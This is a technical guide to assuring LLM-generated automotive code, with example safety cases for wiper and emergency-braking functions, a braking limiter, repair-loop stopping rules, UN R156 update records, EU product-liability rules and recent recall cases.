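| Code review | A second engineer who has not seen the model's explanation (two hours) | A reviewer from another team, with planted faults to measure attention (half a day) |
| Second model | A model from another developer raises objections (one hour to investigate them) | The same, plus regular measurements of the faults that both models miss (a few days for each new model) |
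| Formal contract at ASIL C or D | An outside specialist (about two weeks per module) | An in-house group (about two weeks per module) |
| Confirmation measures | An outside body where no colleague is independent enough (a fee for each project) | A separate safety department (permanent staff) |

Excluding the contract and the outside fee, the small team spends about one person-day on each function. It can buy the confirmation reviews from a company such as DNV, which offers them under *Automotive verification and validation support*. The two engineers should swap roles after each function, so that both learn the signals but neither checks their own work.

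A large supplier that writes contracts for 100 modules a year needs about 200 person-weeks, or four to five full-time engineers. It also has to allow for delays, because a tester in a different department from the developer takes longer to find out what a signal means.

Large suppliers also have a source of error that does not appear on an organisation chart. The developers, the testers and both models may all use the same signal database, and if it wrongly lists 0 as "open" for the hood switch, they will all use the wrong value. The best protection is to open the hood of a real car and read the message from the switch, which takes a few minutes.

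## Accepting, rejecting or containing the code

When the checks are complete, someone has to accept the generated function for use in the car, reject it, or contain it, which means using it only with a simpler program that limits what it can do. Another round of repair postpones that decision, so a project needs rules for when to stop making repairs.

### When to stop repairing

The team should set these rules before the loop starts, because after several failures the next attempt always seems likely to work. A fixed budget, such as two repairs per draft and five fresh drafts, ends most loops. The team should stop earlier in any of these cases:

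- A fault that an earlier round removed comes back. If the third version of the braking function again divides by zero at equal speeds, the model is probably trading one requirement against another.
- The change keeps growing, but nobody can state the cause of the fault. Suppose the first repair of an 88-line module alters 2 lines, the second 15 and the third 60. The reviewer now has a largely new program, and earlier reviews are weak evidence about it.
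- The model can't give a source for a fact that the code depends on. If it justifies a threshold of 1.5 seconds as "a typical value", the loop should stop even in its first round, because passing tests won't make the number right.

If a draft failed because the prompt lacked a documented fact, an engineer adds the fact and starts a fresh draft, since the old one may contain other guesses. If old faults keep returning, narrowing the task often helps. For example, an engineer could write the thresholds and the order of events, and have the model write only the time-to-collision calculation. If nobody can explain the fault, an engineer should take over the function, starting from the log of failed versions.

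Sometimes the best choice is to drop the function. The rule that stops the wipers when the hood opens is a candidate for removal, because a false "open" signal in heavy rain creates a greater hazard than the rule prevents. If the developers can't find a reliable way to recognise a false signal, the car may be safer without the rule.

### Two short safety cases

A safety case starts from a claim, such as "this function is safe enough for this car", then lists the evidence and gives an argument for why it supports the claim. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) gives the sizes of six published assurance cases (a broader term than "safety case"), including one for a medical ventilator. On average they contain 144 claims, 110 pieces of evidence and 99 "defeaters", which are recorded reasons for doubting part of the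 argument.

A much shorter case for the wiper function could look like this.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wipers stay still while someone works under the hood | The code commands "off" whenever the hood signal reads "open", and the motor obeys | Frama-C proof and a trial on the car | Complete |
| The code interprets the hood signal correctly | The signal list matches the real switch | A specialist's confirmation and a message recorded from the car | Complete |
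| A silent switch cannot hide an open hood | The code treats out-of-date data as "open" | Hardware-in-the-loop test with the switch unplugged | Complete |
| The driver keeps the wipers in heavy rain | A faulty hood switch cannot stop them at speed | None | Missing |

The last row blocks release. The existing code stops the wipers at any speed if the hood switch falsely reads "open" or stops sending a signal, and more tests won't change that. The person responsible for the requirements first needs to decide how the function should treat the hood signal at speed. The team can then change the contract and the code, repeat the proof, and test the function with the switch stuck at "open".

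The braking function lacks a different kind of item.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car brakes when a collision is near | The code meets its contract, and the contract matches the requirement | Proof, independent tests, simulated scenarios and a sample of track tests | Complete |
| The code uses the right units | Its inputs match the radar's documentation | A specialist's confirmation and recorded radar messages | Complete |
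| The code finishes within its cycle | The worst case, with 64 tracked objects, fits into the time available | Timing analysis and measurements on the ECU | Complete |
| One false radar report cannot trigger full braking | The five confirmations come from five separate reports | None | Missing |

The missing evidence is the hardware test with one false radar report and two false camera reports. If the radar reports only every 50 milliseconds, the function will fail this test. The code could count only new reports, but five of them would span 200 milliseconds, during which a car at 130 km/h travels seven metres. Someone would then have to reconsider whether five is the right number.

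Some methods express confidence in a safety case as a number. In one that Diemert and Weber describe, a reviewer assigns a probability to each piece of evidence and the method combines the probabilities. For example, three tests might each give 90% confidence that the code reads the hood signal correctly. If the tests are independent and any one would be enough, together they give 99.9%. If all three take the signal's meaning from the same list, they amount to little more than one test, so confidence stays near 90%.

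Diemert and Weber estimate that such methods take 13 to 26 hours for a case with about 350 entries. They assume an average of five minutes per piece of evidence, which isn't long enough to find out whether a hardware test really sent the false reports. The resulting number also doesn't show whether a hazard is missing. They point out that their own example, a fragment of a case for adaptive cruise control, omits the possibility that the driver is mistaken about the car's mode.

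### Records

A safety case applies to one exact version of the code. For each generated function, the project should keep:

- the model's name, version and settings
- the full prompt, including standing instructions
- the context, meaning every file, document and search result that the model received or an agent read
- every rejected version and the reason for rejecting it
- the reports from compilers, checkers, provers and tests
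- the approvals, with the name of each person and the documents they relied on

Each report should include a checksum of the code it covers. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file, and it almost certainly changes if anyone edits the file. Without it, readers couldn't tell whether a clean report belongs to the current code or an earlier version. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 156*, which governs vehicle software updates, also calls for data such as checksums to identify each software version. Documents from the approval process must remain available for at least ten years after production of the vehicle type ends.

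The regulation does not require prompts or rejected versions of the code to be kept, but it makes sense to keep them for as long as the records it does require. The supplier may have withdrawn the model by the end of that period, so engineers can use the records to trace how the code was produced but may not be able to generate it again.

### A braking limiter

A runtime monitor is a small program that runs in the car alongside the generated function and checks each output before it reaches the brakes or another actuator. Engineers can keep the monitor simple enough to prove correct, even if the generated function is too complex for that.

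Suppose the generated braking function can request up to 9 metres per second squared. A limiter between the function and the brakes applies four rules:

1. If the limiter's own reading of the radar and camera confirms an obstacle, it passes on the full request. Its confirmation takes half a second longer than the function's, to filter out brief false reports.
2. Without confirmation, it passes on at most 3 metres per second squared, for a total of 100 cycles, or one second.
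3. After that, it blocks all unconfirmed requests until ten seconds have passed without one. Otherwise the function could brake for a second, pause for one cycle and brake again.
4. If the sensor data is out of date, the limiter treats the obstacle as unconfirmed and warns the driver.

In the earlier motorway example, with two cars at 130 km/h and one second apart, false full braking ends in a collision. With the limiter, the driver behind can avoid the collision by braking gently, at 3 metres per second squared. The last row of the table assumes a real obstacle and ignores the time the brakes need to build up pressure.

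| Situation | Without the limiter | With the limiter |
|---|---|---|
| False request: speed lost before the driver behind reacts | 49 km/h | 11 km/h |
| False request: smallest gap to the car behind | None, because the cars collide | About 32 m |
| Stationary obstacle 75 m ahead | The car stops after 72 m | The car hits the obstacle at 45 km/h |

The limiter therefore makes one hazard much less dangerous and another worse. During the extra half second, the car brakes at 3 instead of 9 metres per second squared, which adds 12 metres to its stopping distance. If the engineers cut the delay to 0.2 seconds, the impact speed falls to 20 km/h, but more false reports get through. They have to base the delay on measurements of how long false reports last and record their reasons in the safety case.

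ISO 26262 allows a project to divide a safety requirement between sufficiently independent parts. For the ASIL D requirement not to brake hard without an obstacle, the project can assign ASIL D to the limiter and only QM to the generated function. The limiter can't prevent the opposite hazard, failing to brake for an obstacle, because it can't add braking that the function never requested. The generated code therefore keeps the full ASIL of the requirement to brake for obstacles unless a second, independently developed function can apply the brakes.

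Dividing the requirement also depends on separating the generated code from the limiter. If the generated code overflows its stack, it could overwrite the limiter's cycle count, so the ECU's hardware should block it from writing to the limiter's memory. If the generated code gets stuck in a long loop, the limiter must still get its share of processor time. Only the limiter may send commands to the brakes, and an interface check like Scania's can confirm that the generated module never calls the brake output directly.

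### Where containment fails

A monitor can't catch a mistake that it shares with the function. Suppose the signal database says that a camera value of 1 means "obstacle", but in this car 1 means "clear". The function requests braking on an empty road, and the monitor reads the same signal and confirms the obstacle. Keeping the two programs in separate memory doesn't prevent this error. The engineer who writes the monitor should take its inputs from a different source where possible, and check them on the real car.

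A rule that is suitable for checking code can be unsuitable for a runtime monitor. One of the event-order rules that Petrovic and colleagues apply to emergency-braking code allows acceleration only before the system detects a pedestrian. This is a reasonable way to find code that speeds up towards a person. But if an engineer copied the rule into a runtime monitor without a way to reset it, the car could not move off again after the pedestrian had crossed. Petrovic and colleagues also allow a language model to help define the rules, so the same misunderstanding could end up in both the rules and the code.

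Containment also needs a safe state. The United Nations regulation defines this as an operating mode without an unreasonable level of risk after a failure, though Kirchner and Knoll use the term differently. When emergency braking fails in a car whose driver is watching the road, the system can switch off and warn the driver, who can still brake. In an eyes-off car, nobody is ready to take over at once, so the car has to keep driving safely until the driver responds, or bring itself to a stop. Both require working brakes and sensors.

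Even the wiper controller can lack a safe state. If it loses both the hood signal and the speed signal, it can't distinguish a parked car with somebody's hand near the linkage from a car driving through heavy rain. Running the wipers could injure the person in the first case, and stopping them could block the driver's view in the second. A monitor can detect the loss of both signals, but neither command is safe in both cases. The engineers would have to add another source, such as a second speed signal, or decide which risk to accept.

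### Changes after release

Before changing released software, engineers carry out an impact analysis, which lists everything the change could affect. For generated code, how much they retest depends on what changed.

| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The language model, but no code in the car | Nothing for the released code. Before the new model edits anything, repeat the probes for guessing. |
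| One constant or condition | All automated tests and proofs, and the hardware and track tests that the change could affect |
| The whole function, after a model regenerated it | Everything, as for a new function |
| The compiler | All tests that run the compiled program, including timing and memory tests on the ECU |
| The meaning of a signal | The checks on every function and monitor that uses the signal |

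A small change in a requirement can lead to a large change in the code if the model rewrites the whole function. Suppose the team wants to raise the braking threshold from 1.5 to 1.6 seconds. The prompt should ask for that edit alone, and a script can reject any version that changes other lines. At a closing speed of 20 metres per second, the car will start braking at 32 metres instead of 30. The team has to rerun the scenarios in which the car must not brake, because a higher threshold makes unwanted braking more likely.

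Regulation 156 classes a change to a configuration parameter as a software update, so it covers this edit. The carmaker has to record the purpose of the update, the functions it may affect, and confirmation that it passed verification and validation. The carmaker must also consider whether earlier test results still cover the car. Emergency braking has its own approval rules in UN Regulation No. 152, so some of those tests may have to be repeated.

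Regulation 156 has applied to new vehicle types in the EU since July 2022, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency. At first it covered only types whose makers issue updates affecting approved characteristics. It has covered all new types since July 2024 and new complete vehicles with such updates since 7 July 2026. Amendments to the regulation became binding on 4 June 2026, according to the United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2025), a service that tracks vehicle rules, summarises the proposed amendments as an update to the provisions on software identification numbers, which identify the approved software in a car.

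The Vehicle Certification Agency describes its assessment as an audit, including interviews, of the manufacturer's management system. A certificate therefore shows that the manufacturer has a process for updates, not that the code in a particular update is correct.

The regulation's recovery rule is similarly limited. If an over-the-air update fails or stops halfway, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state, but the rule doesn't cover an update that installs correctly and then makes the car brake without cause. The carmaker needs its own plan for withdrawing such an update, and has to check that restoring the previous version doesn't bring back a worse fault.

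### Who is responsible

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers earlier ones, so two identical cars can fall under different rules. The new directive explicitly counts software as a product. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

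The carmaker is liable for the whole car, including any defective component it installed or approved, and the supplier of that component is liable too. Neither can use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person, and a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce that liability. A carmaker therefore can't avoid a claim by blaming the language model.

The legal position of the company that made the model is less clear. The model is hard to describe as a component because only the code it generated is in the car. DataGuidance's *EU*, a legal news item, notes that the directive's introduction treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. A claimant might argue on that basis that the model was a defective product, but no court has yet ruled on this under the new directive.

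Under the directive, a court deciding whether a product designed to prevent damage is defective must take into account any failure to do so, such as an emergency brake that doesn't act. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless national law removes this defence. That would be hard to prove for a wrong unit or a reversed switch in a generated braking function, because an ordinary test can reveal both. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects caused by its own later updates or by its failure to supply a necessary safety update.

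Records can decide a product liability case. Once a claimant has made a plausible claim, the court can require the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to do so. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer may rebut either presumption. Without records, it would struggle to show why it trusted the code it accepted, though it may worry that a log of many rejected versions would help the claimant.

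Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December. According to heise online's *Update for liability law*, under the German government's draft it will not matter whether a physical part or a faulty line of code caused the damage. The directive covers manufacturers, importers and other businesses, so the liability of an employee who approved the release depends on other law. Seemann cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a case in which individual software developers took the blame.

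### Recalls and accidents

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published recall or accident that investigators have traced to vehicle code written by a language model. This is only weak evidence that such code is safe, because recall notices usually describe the fault and the remedy, not how the carmaker produced the code. A case could already exist without anyone outside the company knowing.

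Labels in incident databases can suggest that AI wrote faulty vehicle code even when there is no evidence that it did. The OECD's *Ford Recalls Over 4 Million Vehicles* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, attributes a recall to a defect in an "AI-controlled" trailer module. Bloomberg's *Ford Recalls 4.4 Million Vehicles on Trailer Controller Flaw* (2026) describes the same fault as a software glitch that could disable a trailer's lights and brakes. The monitor's summary, itself AI-generated, does not claim that AI wrote the faulty code. A headline such as Carscoops' *Ford Asked AI To Build Better Cars, Then Rehired Humans* (2026) doesn't establish that either.

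The OECD's *Hyundai Recalls 421,000 Vehicles Due to AI Braking System Malfunction* (2026) describes a fault much like the one in the braking example. A software defect made the collision-avoidance system brake unexpectedly, which led to 376 complaints, four crashes and four injuries. The OECD counts this as an AI incident because the system interprets camera images, not because of who or what wrote the software.

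The Hyundai figures also show roughly how rare a dangerous fault can be. If each car had been driven for 300 hours over one year on the road, and each complaint represented one event, the cars braked unexpectedly about once every 336,000 hours. A test fleet of 100 cars, each driven for eight hours a day, would take about 14 months to cover that many hours.
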